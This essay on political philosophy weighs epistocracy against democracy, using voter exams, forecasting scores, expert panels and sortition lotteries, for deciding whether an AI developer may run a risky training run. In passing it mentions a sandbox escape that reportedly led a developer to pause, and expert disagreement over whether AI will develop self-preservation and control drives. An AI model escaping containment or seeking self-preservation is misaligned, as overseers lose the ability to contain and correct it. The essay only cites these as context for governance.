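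An epistocrat could try to answer this objection by giving extra votes to a sample of graduates with the same mix of races, classes and genders as the whole population. If someone pointed out that the sample had the wrong mix of religions, the epistocrat could correct that too. But someone else might suspect that graduates are more likely to be racist, which no survey could reliably measure. Another person might suspect only that education goes along with some harmful trait nobody has thought of. Estlund invents an example in which, without anyone knowing it, educated people are more sexually frustrated and so pass puritanical laws.

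He doubts that either suspicion is crazy or malicious, given how privileged groups have ruled in the past. If either is reasonable, it rules out the extra votes, even if it is just as reasonable to think that graduates would rule better.

The same reasoning counts against giving victims of injustice extra votes on the ground that they understand justice best, since their suffering might have harmed their judgement in other ways. It also doesn't support the idea that equal votes lead to wiser decisions. Estlund says a defence of strictly equal voting would have to appeal to something else, such as fairness or equal respect. He does not offer such a defence, and doubts that votes must always be equal. A voter in Rhode Island, for instance, has more influence over who becomes president than a voter in New York.

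### Enoch's doubts about the requirement

The philosopher David Enoch complained that Estlund mostly defends the requirement against objections and offers little positive argument for it. Estlund agrees that he offers little, but his main argument extends the idea of toleration. He says it seems wrong for some people to coerce others who hold reasonable and conscientious views if nothing in those views gives them a reason to accept the coercion. He adds that every argument has to start from some premise, so Enoch needs to show what is wrong with this one.

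Enoch also thinks that Estlund's decisions about who is qualified are ad hoc. Estlund replies that people can judge particular cases without a general theory. Enoch does this himself when he says, without a complete theory of what is good or bad, that it would be bad to subject atheists to Catholic doctrine.

This is a fair reply about Nazis and fairies, where nearly everyone agrees, but it is much weaker when the objection is a vague suspicion of unknown biases. The case against Mill depends on counting that suspicion as qualified, and Mill's defenders would say it should not count. Since the two sides share no judgement on this point, Estlund cannot appeal to one to settle the matter.

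Jay makes a related point with the example of a road accident, where a bystander who knows first aid is in charge of helping the injured simply because of that knowledge. Expertise therefore seems to give people authority sometimes, and Jay thinks Estlund needs to explain why politics is different. The best answer is probably that first aid meets the requirement, because everyone at the scene wants the same thing and no reasonable person would deny that someone with training is better at it. In politics, people rarely all want the same thing, and some reasonable people will usually deny that the experts are better at achieving it.

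### Lippert-Rasmussen on plural voting

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a critic cited in Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* (2016), argues that the requirement does not rule out extra votes for educated people. Traits that go along with education could improve their judgement instead of harming it. For example, graduates might come disproportionately from a minority with fewer racial prejudices. If good surveys showed that graduates were less biased than other people, citizens who knew the results could no longer reasonably object on grounds of bias.

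Someone could still worry about biases that no survey had looked for. Lippert-Rasmussen replies that this worry applies whether votes are equal or unequal, because the electorate as a whole might also have biases that nobody has noticed, as past majorities did. He thinks an objection cannot count as qualified if it applies just as much to the alternative, because votes have to be either equal or unequal, and then no system could ever be acceptable.

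A defender of Estlund could say that reasonable doubt about whether graduates would improve decisions removes the justification for giving them extra votes. The same doubt does not undermine equal voting, which does not assume that the whole electorate is wiser than its graduates. On this view, everyone should keep one vote if nobody can settle who is wiser.

This is a good reply, but it assumes that people should fall back on equal votes when they disagree. Estlund's argument about hidden biases cannot justify that assumption, and he admits that the case for equal voting would have to come from fairness or respect. His objection to Mill therefore seems to depend on the kind of value he hoped to do without.

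Lippert-Rasmussen also imagines a country where nearly everyone is a Nazi. The Nazis' objections would not count, so the requirement would not stop the few other citizens from ruling them. Estlund could accept this result without much difficulty, but it means the requirement protects equal voting only where the people who would lose power are reasonable.

### Brennan's lesser injustice

Brennan concedes for the sake of argument that an exam for voters would fail the requirement. One of his examples is Sally, who knows nothing about the candidates but votes as her clever and reasonable sister advises. Sally may be a competent voter, but she would fail the exam. In another example, one candidate would help the economy but damage civil liberties. A voter who thinks liberty matters far more in this election could reasonably object to an exam that excludes people for not knowing economics.

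He then argues that universal suffrage is worse. Voting ages also fail the requirement, because they exclude some well-informed 17-year-olds. He considers this a real but fairly small injustice, and thinks a well-run exam would be about as unjust. He compares universal suffrage to enforcing every jury's verdict, even when there is proof that the jury was incompetent. He adds that democracy may fail the requirement too, since a reasonable person could object to living under incompetent decisions.

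The comparison with voting ages is partly persuasive. Estlund supports excluding children, and admits in a footnote that the usual reason for doing so raises an important challenge to his argument, which he does not address. But every adult was once too young to vote, so a voting age treats people alike over a lifetime, while an exam might exclude some adults permanently. Brennan answers that nearly anyone could pass with enough effort. That effort would be much greater for someone who left school early and works long hours.

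His comparison with juries is less convincing. A court can sometimes prove that a particular jury ignored the evidence, but it would be much harder to prove that most voters in a particular election did so. A government might claim to have such proof only because it disliked the result.

Brennan only wants to keep incompetent people from having power over others. Hall, in a thesis at Arizona State University, similarly argues that reasonable people could reject a scheme that gives experts more power, but not one that gives the ignorant less. In an election, though, reducing one group's share of power increases the other's. If 40 of 100 voters lose the vote, each of the other 60 goes from having 1/100 of the power to 1/60. Someone also has to decide which 40 are ignorant, and those 40 can still ask why others get to decide and they don't.

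Brennan's argument depends most on the quality of the exam. He says an exam becomes less objectionable as the evidence that it identifies competent people improves, and that no reasonable person could object if the evidence were indisputable. By the same standard, an exam is most objectionable where nobody can check whether the people who pass make better decisions, as with AI catastrophe. Even for ordinary elections, Brennan does not claim to know that exams would improve results, and he suggests trying one in a single American state first.

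### Viehoff's way around the requirement

Viehoff also rejects rule by experts, but without relying on the requirement, which he thinks has serious problems. He thinks the most plausible reason anyone would have a duty to obey an expert is that obeying helps people do what they ought to do. If a passenger has a heart attack on a plane and a doctor tells the person in the next seat how to help, that person should obey, because the doctor's instructions make up for their lack of medical knowledge.

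Obedience makes up for someone's poor judgement only if they can tell whom to obey. Suppose a citizen would be right about a question 60 per cent of the time, and has to choose between a real expert who is right 80 per cent of the time and an impostor who is right 30 per cent of the time. If *q* is the chance of choosing the real expert, a citizen who obeys will be right with probability

0.8*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.5*q*

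This is greater than 60 per cent only if *q* is too, so a citizen who is no better at spotting experts than at answering the question gains nothing by obeying them.

Political authority also requires most citizens to identify the same expert. Viehoff thinks this is unlikely because laws tell people what to do, all things considered, so a political expert needs good moral judgement. People can tell whether shoes fit without knowing how to make them, but they have to use their own moral judgement to assess someone else's, so citizens with different values will choose different experts. Anna, who would refuse permission to train at a 3 per cent risk of catastrophe, would probably find Ben's chosen expert reckless.

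A state could instead teach people to obey anyone with some visible mark, such as a degree, without telling them that it is meant to indicate expertise. Viehoff expects that people who wanted power would then acquire the mark without the expertise. Citizens who did not know what the mark was for would be unlikely to notice that it no longer indicated expertise.

In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter is more willing to base authority on knowledge, but she too thinks that complex political issues often lack robust enough expertise.

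Viehoff's argument applies only to people who claim that others should obey them because they are experts. He allows expertise to count when someone fills an office whose authority comes from another source. If an elected legislature set up the licensing body, citizens could be better off with more reliable members even if they could not tell who those members were. He would still weigh that benefit against the value of deciding as equals. Estlund is also not sure he would want to reject the extra power of judges and appointed officials. Both arguments are therefore much stronger against taking votes from citizens than against appointing experts whom elected politicians can replace.

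Viehoff acknowledges that his argument also depends on facts about modern societies. If citizens came to agree about values and could reliably identify the best judges, the argument would no longer count against obeying those judges. It also addresses only whether people have a duty to obey experts, leaving aside whether experts may coerce them.

### Does the requirement pass its own test?

Estlund wants every claim used to justify political power to be acceptable to all qualified points of view. This requirement is itself such a claim, so it has to meet its own standard. To show why this is difficult, Lister (2010), in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority*, uses Estlund's example of a version of the requirement that counts only redheads as qualified. Many redheads would say that other people's objections matter too, so this version would fail its own test. To pass, a version must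 pick out a group whose members all agree that they, and only they, are qualified.

Lister doubts that any realistic group would agree on who is qualified. Suppose political outlooks are numbered along a line, and people regard only outlooks within two places of their own as reasonable. If outlooks 3 to 7 are qualified, people at 3 will reject 7. A 4–6 range also fails. All three outlooks accept one another, but people at 4 also accept 2 and 3, which the range leaves out.

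Estlund's solution is to count nobody as qualified unless they accept the correct standard of who is qualified. Lister objects that all qualified people would then agree on the standard by definition, so the test would prove nothing. Estlund does say that the requirement has to be true as well as acceptable, since a religious sect might also agree that only its own members count. Rejection by some reasonable people would not discredit a true moral principle. But defenders of epistocracy also think their principle is true, so Estlund cannot present the requirement as neutral between his view and theirs.

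The philosopher Thomas Nagel has a weaker standard that avoids the problem. A policy needs only a plausible defence based on values that reasonable people share, even if some of them reject the policy itself. Nagel's standard could itself be defended in this way, but so might Mill's extra votes, because Mill can appeal to the shared aim of governing well. Lister points out that Estlund's case against Mill needs the strict standard, which would also threaten many ordinary laws that reasonable people object to, such as redistributive taxes.

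Another way out is to require that everyone could accept an arrangement, but for their own reasons. The requirement itself would then not have to be among the reasons that everyone shares. Epistocracy would still fail if some reasonable people could not accept it. But whether they could accept it depends on what happens when people do not agree, which Lister calls the default. Most people would accept either epistocracy or democracy over no government at all, and some would reject either if they could have the other. Estlund again needs a reason for equal votes to be the default.

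### How much of the argument survives

Estlund (2019) later questioned how much an argument like his can justify. In *Epistocratic Paternalism*, he asks why it should matter so much that mistaken people could accept a system, if insisting on this leads to much worse and less just decisions. He compares epistocracy with overruling someone for their own good. Adults have a right to make their own mistakes, but parents may overrule a small child because the gap in competence is so large. A large enough gap between voters might similarly outweigh people's right not to live under others who have more power over them than they have in return. He thinks democrats may be able to answer this challenge but cannot ignore it.

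None of these objections defeats the point that expertise does not by itself give someone authority. Even Brennan does not argue from expertise to authority, and Viehoff gives a different reason for rejecting that inference. Estlund also claims that reasonable doubts about hidden biases are enough to rule out extra votes. This holds only if citizens should have equal votes until someone shows otherwise. Many people would accept that condition on grounds of fairness or respect, but an epistocrat who cares only about good decisions has no reason to.

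Even if equal votes are the default, a large and proven improvement in decisions might justify departing from them. Fewer people would also have a reasonable objection, since they could look at the evidence. Without proof, citizens who lost power would have reasonable doubts about the ranking, and its defenders could show them no benefit in return.

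## Is there any test of competence on AI risk that all reasonable citizens could accept?

Anyone who wants to use a degree, a score or an exam to choose who judges the risk of AI catastrophe has to claim that people who qualify judge it better than people who don't. Under the qualified acceptability requirement, that claim cannot justify giving them power if a reasonable citizen could doubt it.

The requirement may be narrower than it looks. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, notes that Estlund's rule against ranking citizens covers only their normative political wisdom, meaning their judgement about what ought to be done. Ranking people by how well they estimate the chance of catastrophe might be allowed. But members of the licensing body also approve or refuse the developer's request, and Anna and Ben would vote differently even with the same estimate. The wider requirement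 also covers every claim used to justify power, including claims of fact.

| Criterion | What a reasonable citizen could object | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | People with equally good degrees disagree about catastrophe, and some work for the companies that want permission | Scientific fields already have trusted standards for who is an expert |
| Forecasting scores | Nobody knows whether skill on short-run questions carries over to catastrophe | Anyone can check the scores, and they reward people for being right |
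| Competence exam | The choice of questions affects which side passes | Examiners can ask only about facts that no expert disputes |

### Why bridge engineers can have licences

Jeffrey replies in defense of credentials in *Limited Epistocracy and Political Inclusion*. She supports rule by expert institutions within their own fields, such as public health or climate science. People may never agree on who is an expert in politics, but doctors and scientists already have standards for expertise in their own subjects, and most other people trust those standards. Because the standards come from outside politics, Jeffrey thinks we needn't worry that political bias will affect who counts as an expert.

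Competence tests work well for bridges. Many countries license the engineers who design them, and few people mind. In *Representative Democracy as Defensible Epistocracy*, Landa and Pevnick make the same point about airline pilots, who have to pass exams because other people's lives depend on them. People can also measure the benefit of a licence. Suppose 1 in 10,000 bridges designed by licensed engineers collapses, compared with 1 in 1,000 designed by unlicensed ones. A citizen who saw those figures and still thought the licence made no difference would be ignoring the evidence.

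Licensing can work when experts disagree about the answers, as long as people agree on what makes someone competent to give them. Bridge engineers disagree about the best design for a particular river, for instance, but they calculate loads in much the same way and would mostly agree on who is unfit to do the job. People don't agree on what makes someone competent to judge the risk of AI catastrophe. Researchers have no established method for estimating that risk, and machine-learning researchers and safety researchers have reasons to distrust each other's judgement.

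Deep disagreement among experts therefore strengthens the citizen's objection. Someone who distrusts a panel of safety researchers can cite machine-learning professors who share the doubt, and vice versa. A doubt that many well-qualified people share is hard to dismiss as crazy or malicious. Jeffrey thinks it is irrational to disbelieve an expert institution without a separate reason to distrust it, but a large group of equally qualified opponents is a good reason.

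A few dissenters can't be enough to make a test unacceptable, because then no profession could have licences. AI experts agree about some tasks, and reasonable citizens could probably accept a licence for auditors who check a model's perplexity. That licence would grant much less authority than a seat on the deciding body, just as an engineer's licence lets someone design a bridge but not decide whether the town should pay for one.

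### What a forecasting score proves

Forecasting scores are harder to reject. Estlund quotes Mill as wanting extra influence to rest on grounds that other people could understand and see as just. A Brier score is easier to understand than a doctorate, since anyone can redo the arithmetic. Forecasting is also open to everyone, so a bus driver with good scores would rank above a professor with bad ones.

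Suppose the law gives seats on the licensing body to the top 2 per cent of forecasters. No reasonable citizen could deny that these people did better on the questions they answered. If there were enough questions, it would also be hard to deny that they will probably do better than most people on next year's elections and oil prices. But to justify giving these forecasters power, the law's defenders have to say that the forecasters are also better judges of catastrophe.

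How much better depends on the correlation between the two skills. If skill follows a bell curve, the top 2 per cent are on average about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean on ordinary questions. Their expected advantage on catastrophe is 2.4 times the correlation:

| Correlation between the two skills | Expected advantage on catastrophe (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 |
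| 0 | 0 |
| −0.1 | −0.24 |

Nobody can measure this correlation, because that would require many catastrophes and forecasters who survived them. It could be negative, since forecasters score well in calm years by expecting more calm years.

People who understand probability and change their minds when the evidence changes probably have some advantage on any question, which is a good reason to listen to them. A defender could therefore argue that a small positive correlation is still the best guess. But the requirement is met only if a citizen who puts the correlation at zero is being unreasonable. The largest study on the subject, the 2022 tournament, gives that citizen no reason to reconsider, because accuracy on short-run questions had almost no link with beliefs about risks by 2100.

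Somebody also has to choose which questions and years the test covers, and checking the arithmetic would not check those choices. A rule based on the 18 months that Todd studied could have let the leaders of AI companies judge their own requests. A citizen could object to this without suspecting anyone of a hidden bias.

Forecasting scores therefore fail as a basis for power over this decision, though they come closer to passing than credentials do. They would come closer still if later results showed that accuracy lasts over decades and extends to large, sudden changes. If the body's only job were to forecast ordinary AI incidents, current evidence would be good enough to justify giving out seats based on scores.

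### Asking only what nobody disputes

An exam could avoid some of these problems if examiners left out everything contested. Gibbons (2021) proposes this in *Political Disagreement and Minimal Epistocracy*. He is answering the philosopher Julian Reiss, who argued that social scientists disagree about so much that nobody can say for certain which voters know more. Gibbons replies that some politically important facts are not social science, such as who passed a law, how a government spends its budget and what each candidate promises. Experts don't dispute these facts and anyone can look them up. A "minimal epistocracy" would give more power to people who know them.

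Voters who get the facts wrong can defeat their own aims. Someone who wants a training run stopped might vote for a candidate who has promised to approve it. That is a mistake however likely catastrophe is, so an examiner could count it as one without taking a side on the risk. An AI exam might test whether voters know what limit the law sets, who can refuse permission, and which candidates want to loosen the rules.

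But a citizen could accept every answer on the exam and still reject how the state uses the results. Gibbons leaves open whether people who know the basic facts make better decisions overall. They might know who can refuse permission without knowing whether the safeguards will hold. In *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, a later reply to Méndez, Gibbons grants that fuller kinds of competence are much harder to test for, and that the risk of abuse might outweigh any benefits of epistocracy. A milder remedy is to print the facts on the ballot paper. Nobody would lose a vote, though some voters would not read the facts.

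### Setting the bar low

Brennan's exam would exclude incompetent voters without trying to select the best ones. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, he compares it to a driving test and to the rule that surgeons need medical degrees. He argues that the rule for surgeons is fair even if past oppression has kept some groups out of medical school, because the injustice lies in the oppression. Patients from those groups also benefit from competent surgeons, and a hospital can show this by counting deaths. But citizens who failed an exam on AI would lose their votes without any evidence that this had made them safer.

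A low bar also achieves little. Suppose an exam excludes 5 per cent of voters. Those voters would be right about the developer's request 40 per cent of the time, and everyone else would be right 55 per cent of the time. Excluding them raises the average voter's accuracy from 54.25 to 55 per cent. A larger improvement would usually require excluding more people, which would give a larger number of reasonable citizens grounds to complain.

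According to *Democratic Legitimacy and the Competence Obligation*, voters need more competence when a vote has more serious consequences. Few votes could matter more than one that affects the chance of human extinction, so on this view a test easy enough for nearly everyone to accept would be too easy for such a vote.

A low bar makes more sense for seats on the licensing body. Hardly anyone would object if the law required members to know that 9 in 100 is a smaller chance than 1 in 10. No citizen would lose a vote, and the rule would keep out a few people who could not follow the evidence. But millions of people would still be eligible, so someone would have to choose among them.

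### Would the same objections rule out democracy?

Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, agrees with Lippert-Rasmussen that Estlund's kind of objection proves too much. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection to one form of government is sound only if it doesn't also rule out every other plausible form. Anyone who thinks some government is legitimate should accept this constraint, because an objection that ruled out every plausible form would lead to anarchism.

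Mulligan then applies Estlund's objection to democracy. He grants that if voters are each right 52 per cent of the time and err independently, a majority vote among more than 2,633 of them is more likely to be right than a despot who is right 98 per cent of the time. But voters might share biases that cancel out this advantage. He cites Bryan Caplan's research, which found that the American public underestimates the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners. Mulligan argues that if possible biases are enough to disqualify the educated, they also disqualify the whole electorate.

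The same is true of AI. The public might fear AI too much because of films, or too little because most people rarely think about it. Mulligan is right that a mere suspicion of hidden bias can't settle who should rule on the developer's request. He wants a stricter definition of a reasonable objection, one that requires some evidence, though not decisive evidence.

The objections to AI criteria would meet that standard, because survey and tournament results support them. Mulligan's argument therefore supports a board of AI experts less than it supports Mill's graduates. He also concedes that he has shown only that one argument against epistocracy fails, not that epistocracy is justified.

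An epistocrat could still reply that the electorate has no record of judging catastrophe either. This reply is weaker if equal votes are the default, but Mulligan denies that they are. He thinks the default is that no one has authority, and he points out that American agencies already make binding rules that voters have little control over.

If nobody had authority over AI training, though, the developer would decide alone, and everyone else would bear the risk without being asked. Reasonable citizens could object to that at least as strongly as to a board of experts. Having no authority is therefore a poor fallback here, but showing that equal votes are a better one requires an appeal to fairness.

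### Letting citizens choose

Citizens could also choose the criterion themselves. Brennan has suggested a popular vote on the definition of competence. He has also sketched an alternative in which 21 citizens would write the definition, picked by alternating lotteries and votes to make bribery difficult. Either method would be fairer than letting a minister decide. But if the majority chose a criterion that ranked citizens, those who voted against it could still object to the ranking. A criterion that applied only to seats on the licensing body and expired after a few years would be easier to accept.

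In an election, each voter can use a different criterion. One might choose a candidate with a doctorate, another a candidate with a good forecasting record, and another someone who shares their attitude to risk. Landa and Pevnick argue that well-designed elections already produce a kind of epistocracy in this way, without the ranking that Estlund objects to.

They argue in part that holding office makes people more competent. A legislator's vote is far more likely to decide the outcome than a citizen's, so legislators have more reason to study the issue. They can also lose the next election, which gives them a reason to use their power for the public's benefit. These effects would work on any reasonably able person, so nobody has to agree in advance on who is wise.

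Voters can also learn who governs well and remove those who don't. If clever leaders share a harmful bias, voters will notice the bad results and try someone else. Landa and Pevnick accept that elected officials rule over other people, but say that no fixed class of citizens has a permanent claim to do so. Regular turnover alone would not be enough. They imagine a country that gives everyone an IQ test every four years and lets only the top tenth vote. The voters would change, but ranking citizens this way would be just as objectionable as if the same people always voted.

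Elections therefore meet the requirement better than any of the tests, but they may not select good judges of catastrophe. Suppose one legislator backs two training runs during a term, each with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, while another opposes both. There is a 98 per cent chance that neither run causes one. The first legislator can then campaign on new medicines, while the second has to explain trying to delay them. Voters who judge by results would usually reward the legislator who took the larger risk.

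Landa and Pevnick acknowledge much of this difficulty. They expect voters to police only the results they can see before an election, and they warn that a long gap between a decision and its results encourages politicians to pander. They give a high tolerance for risk as an example of a bias that competent leaders might share. Voters would eventually see the damage from most policies, but they might see an AI catastrophe only once, when it is too late to correct the policy that led to it.

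More openness about failures would help. Landa and Pevnick argue that officials behave better when voters could easily find out about their failures, even if few voters bother to look. A law that made developers publish near misses, such as the sandbox escape that led OpenAI to pause in September, would give rival candidates something to campaign on before a disaster. Voters would then learn who handles small incidents well, though this may not show who would do so in a large one.

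### Giving experts a hearing

People can take part in a discussion without voting on its outcome. Estlund makes this point on the epistocrat's behalf, since a wise elite could listen to everyone and then vote alone. By the same reasoning, experts could tell the legislature what they think and leave the decision to it.

The requirement restricts authority and coercive power, so it does not apply to advice that legislators are free to reject. Jeffrey also separates advice from authority. Health experts who advise the US Congress make recommendations, whereas the institutions she has in mind would issue verdicts that bind citizens without an elected official's approval. For example, she imagines merging the American weather service with the disaster relief agency, so that a finding of an emergency would automatically trigger the agency's powers.

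Values-only voting on AI could also give experts real power. If citizens set the tolerable risk at 2 per cent, an expert panel's estimate of the risk would decide each case, so the panel's power would need a justification that reasonable citizens could accept. The estimate would be much closer to advice if the legislature could overrule the panel by an ordinary vote.

Jeffrey would protect citizens' role by having expert institutions offer several options instead of issuing one command. For example, a panel might let elected politicians choose whether a developer should wait a year, train a smaller model or pass further tests. This gives politicians a real choice, but only among the options the panel selects.

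It is easier to add people as witnesses than as voting members of a board, because each new member reduces the others' share of the power, while a new witness takes little away from the other witnesses. The legislature could hear from safety researchers, company engineers and superforecasters without ranking them, and publish each witness's employer and forecasting record beside their estimate of the risk. Citizens who think forecasting records are irrelevant to catastrophic risk could ignore them. The choice of witnesses would still matter, since legislators who heard only from the developer's staff could easily be misled.

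Landa and Pevnick give a separate reason to leave the final decision to a general legislature. A body that handles only one issue is poorly equipped to judge the harm its decisions cause in other areas. AI specialists may know a lot about safeguards but very little about how a year's delay would affect hospitals or national defence.

Even if everyone agreed on who the experts were, it might be a mistake to let them decide. Lippert-Rasmussen points out that people may resist rules made by experts but accept being outvoted. Suppose that, if every developer complied, an expert board's strict limit would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points and a legislature's weaker limit would reduce it by 1.5. If only half the developers obeyed the board but nine-tenths obeyed the legislature, and the benefit was proportional to compliance, the weaker limit would reduce the risk more, by 1.35 points rather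 than 1.

Advice helps only people who have time to study it. Legislators have staff to do that, but most of the citizens who elect them would never read the testimony.

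## How would an enfranchisement lottery decide on AI risk?

An enfranchisement lottery would give a small number of citizens time to study the testimony, and let only them vote. In López-Guerra's scheme, a random draw before each election excludes all but a sample of the people who could normally vote. He calls those who remain "pre-voters" because he assumes that they, like the people excluded, know too little to vote. They become voters by going through a competence-building process, in which they might question candidates, listen to experts or deliberate in small groups.

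In *Una alternativa al sufragio universal* (2016), López-Guerra compares the draw to tasting a spoonful of well-stirred soup. A large random sample would contain the same mix of people as the whole electorate, so it would vote much as the electorate would. Any change in the result should therefore come from the training. He leaves most of the details open, such as who decides what the voters need to know, and asks readers to imagine the best version they can.

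López-Guerra used to rate the lottery below universal suffrage. His 2011 paper, *The enfranchisement lottery*, concluded that it would produce better-informed voters, but that people were more likely to see an ordinary election as fair, which helps to keep a country stable. By 2021 he was calling the lottery "undefeated", meaning that no other way of allocating votes is clearly better in the places that suit it best. That limit brings the later claim close to what he said in the comments on *The Enfranchisement Lottery*, a blog post about the 2011 paper, where he suggested that the lottery might be preferable in rich countries with a fairly strong rule of law, such as Britain and the United States.

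### From the draw to the vote

López-Guerra designed the lottery to select voters who elect representatives, so those voters could elect the legislators who appoint the licensing body. A government could also adapt the lottery so that the selected voters decide on the developer's request directly. Suppose it draws 1,000 adults and pays them to attend for a week, the longest training López-Guerra considers. They learn the legal limit and how the developer tested its safeguards, hear from specialists and ask questions. On the last day they vote in secret to approve or refuse the request. The next request goes to 1,000 different people.

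If 55 per cent of the public would refuse permission after the same training, the sample will probably refuse too. With *n* voters, the share who refuse will be 55 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.55 × 0.45 ÷ *n*). That is about 4.1 percentage points for 150 voters and 1.6 for 1,000. The table gives the chance that the sample sides with the majority of the informed public, if a coin toss settles ties:

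| Informed public on the winning side | 150 voters | 1,000 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 60% | 74% |
| 52% | 69% | 90% |
| 55% | 89% | 99.9% |

*The Panel Complexity of Sortition* (Brustle, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2025) proves that the number of people a random panel needs to be representative, within a chosen margin of error, does not depend on the size of the country's population. Halving the margin requires about four times as many people.

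Very small panels can easily be unrepresentative. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can "sortition" sort out the problem of political ignorance?*, Somin notes that if 20 people are drawn from a population split equally between two parties, one party will have at least 60 per cent of the panel more than half the time. Representing small minorities takes a larger sample still. López-Guerra calculates that a group of 500,000 in an electorate of 100 million would have five members in a sample of 1,000 on average, and almost always at least one. A sample of 150 would include no one from the group about 47 per cent of the time.

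All of this assumes that everyone picked takes part. In practice some people decline, and *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) notes that volunteers tend to be older and more educated. Organisers of citizens' assemblies therefore invite a large random sample, then select a panel at random from those who accept, as *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) describes. They can correct a skewed pool by favouring groups with too few volunteers, but *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) points out that volunteers then cannot all have exactly the same chance of selection.

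On AI, the most important skew might be in attitudes. Suppose 40 per cent of the public is worried about AI catastrophe, and 10 per cent of worried people accept the invitation, compared with 5 per cent of everyone else. About 57 per cent of the volunteers would then be worried, and balancing them by age and education might not correct this. *The representativity of a random sample* (2016), a post on a blog about sortition (choosing people by lot), argues that service must be compulsory for this reason, as it is for juries. López-Guerra also leaves open whether service would be compulsory.

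### When the specialists split

López-Guerra's training relies on panels of specialists for the difficult task of assessing candidates' claims. Candidates would have to publish specific proposals and state the benefits they expected, and voters would learn how the specialists scored these claims. For the developer's request, 50 AI specialists could score the claim that the safeguards will hold.

The device works well when nearly all the specialists give the same answer, as the economists did on the 2017 American tax reform. But the AI experts in Severin Field's survey split almost evenly on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. If a profession is evenly divided, a panel of 50 of its members would still report a majority of at least 60 per cent for one side about a fifth of the time by chance, and voters might mistake that for a real majority in the profession.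 The list the organisers drew the panel from would matter even more, since a panel of safety researchers would produce much gloomier scores than a panel of engineers at AI companies.

López-Guerra argues that when voters struggle to rank options because they are very similar, a mistake does little harm, since the options are about equally good. This argument doesn't apply to a decision on AI risk, where approving and refusing might have enormously different results and specialists are split because nobody knows which is worse.

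What could the organisers tell the voters instead? Suppose 20 of the 50 specialists put the chance that the training run will lead to catastrophe at 0.5 per cent, 15 put it at 3 per cent and 15 put it at 20 per cent.

One remedy is to show voters this spread. Doing so would be honest, and the spread takes only a minute to read, but voters would still have to turn it into a decision. The median estimate is 3 per cent and the mean is 7.1 per cent, so Ben, who accepts risks of up to 5 per cent, would approve if he used the median and refuse if he used the mean. The mean is the right figure for someone who thinks each specialist is equally likely to be correct, but it depends heavily on the 15 most worried specialists. If they had said 10 per cent, the mean would be 4.1 per cent and Ben would approve either way.

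The voters could also hear the rival arguments. López-Guerra suggests the jury trial as a general model for the training, and advocates for each side could call experts and question the other side's. *The representativity of a random sample* proposes that voters only listen and then vote in secret, because the most politically engaged members would dominate any discussion. Discussion would also make the votes less independent. If 1,000 voters met in groups of ten, and votes within a group had a correlation of 0.2, they would represent the public only as well as about 360 independent voters. If 55 per cent of the informed public favoured one side, the chance that a majority of the voters would favour it too would fall from 99.9 to about 97 per cent. That seems a small loss for letting people test their ideas on one another, although with 150 voters the chance would fall from 89 to about 77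 per cent.

The bigger problem with having voters hear the arguments is that it gives up López-Guerra's best defence of the lottery, his claim that voters only need to know which policy the research favours, not why. Voters choosing between LeCun's spam filter analogy and Yampolskiy's perpetual motion machine analogy have to judge the reasons, so Goldman's warning about practised debaters applies to them. Two teams of advocates would also leave little room for people such as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who fit neither side.

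The last remedy is to ask voters only how much risk to accept. Each would state the highest chance of catastrophe they would tolerate in return for the system's benefits, and the median answer would become the limit. With 1,000 voters, the median would fall between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the informed public's answers about 95 per cent of the time. This vote would settle part of the question that Altman and Brockman leave to society.

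But a limit of 5 per cent would not settle the request when the median estimate is 3 per cent and the mean is 7.1. The voters could also decide in advance how much disagreement to tolerate. For instance, they might require the developer to wait if more than a quarter of the specialists put the risk above the limit. Here 30 per cent do, so the developer would have to wait. This is probably the best of the remedies for AI, because voters would be making a judgement that specialists have no special claim to make. Voters would still need to see the spread of estimates before choosing such a rule. The wording of the ballot would also need testing, since people's estimates of extinction risk change enormously when organisers ask for odds instead of percentages.

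### How much can a week teach?

Brennan doubts that a few days of training would be enough, and he thinks it would be easier to pick out competent people than to create them. López-Guerra admits that some people would leave the training without having learned much, whereas nearly everyone who passes an exam has the knowledge it tests. But he answers that what matters is how often the electorate as a whole gets the answer wrong, not how many voters are incompetent.

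Suppose 800 of the 1,000 voters learn the material and are right 60 per cent of the time, while the other 200 learn nothing and are right half the time. The average voter is then right 58 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if everyone had learned. If voters err independently, the majority is almost certain to be right in both cases. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right about as often as a single voter, and the 200 who learned nothing lower its accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. López-Guerra's reply is therefore convincing, provided that the training contains something worth learning. When specialists disagree on the main question, even a voter who masters the material learns only that specialists disagree. Brennan's objection is weak against a vote on how much risk to tolerate, because a week is a reasonable time to think about that.

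Somin argues that no short course could cover the many issues a modern government deals with. López-Guerra thinks this is the wrong standard, since the lottery only has to do better than the alternatives. A vote on a single request would mostly avoid the problem of covering so many issues, but Somin adds that groups who study one subject may neglect trade-offs with others. The 1,000 voters would therefore need to hear from doctors as well as AI specialists to judge how much a delay would harm patients.

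He does grant that the lottery has one advantage, since people in a small group have more reason to pay attention. Each voter in an evenly divided group of 1,000 has about a 1 in 40 chance of casting the deciding vote, compared with about 1 in 12,500 in an evenly divided electorate of 100 million.

### Who writes the briefing?

A biased briefing would do more damage than a lazy voter. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Should We Replace Traditional Elections with Sortition?*, Somin warns that governments could skew the sampling method, the choice of presenters and the framing of the issues. Suppose 55 per cent of the public would refuse permission after a fair briefing, but only 49 per cent after a slanted one. With the slanted briefing, a sample of 150 would refuse about 40 per cent of the time, and a sample of 1,000 only about 26 per cent. A larger sample reduces the risk of an unlucky draw, but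 it makes a slanted briefing more likely to succeed.

López-Guerra thinks exams are just as easy to bias. He points out that election campaigns are supposed to inform voters but often mislead them, and argues that the sensible response is to design campaigns better instead of abolishing them. But he accepts that universal suffrage is safer in countries with weak or corrupt institutions.

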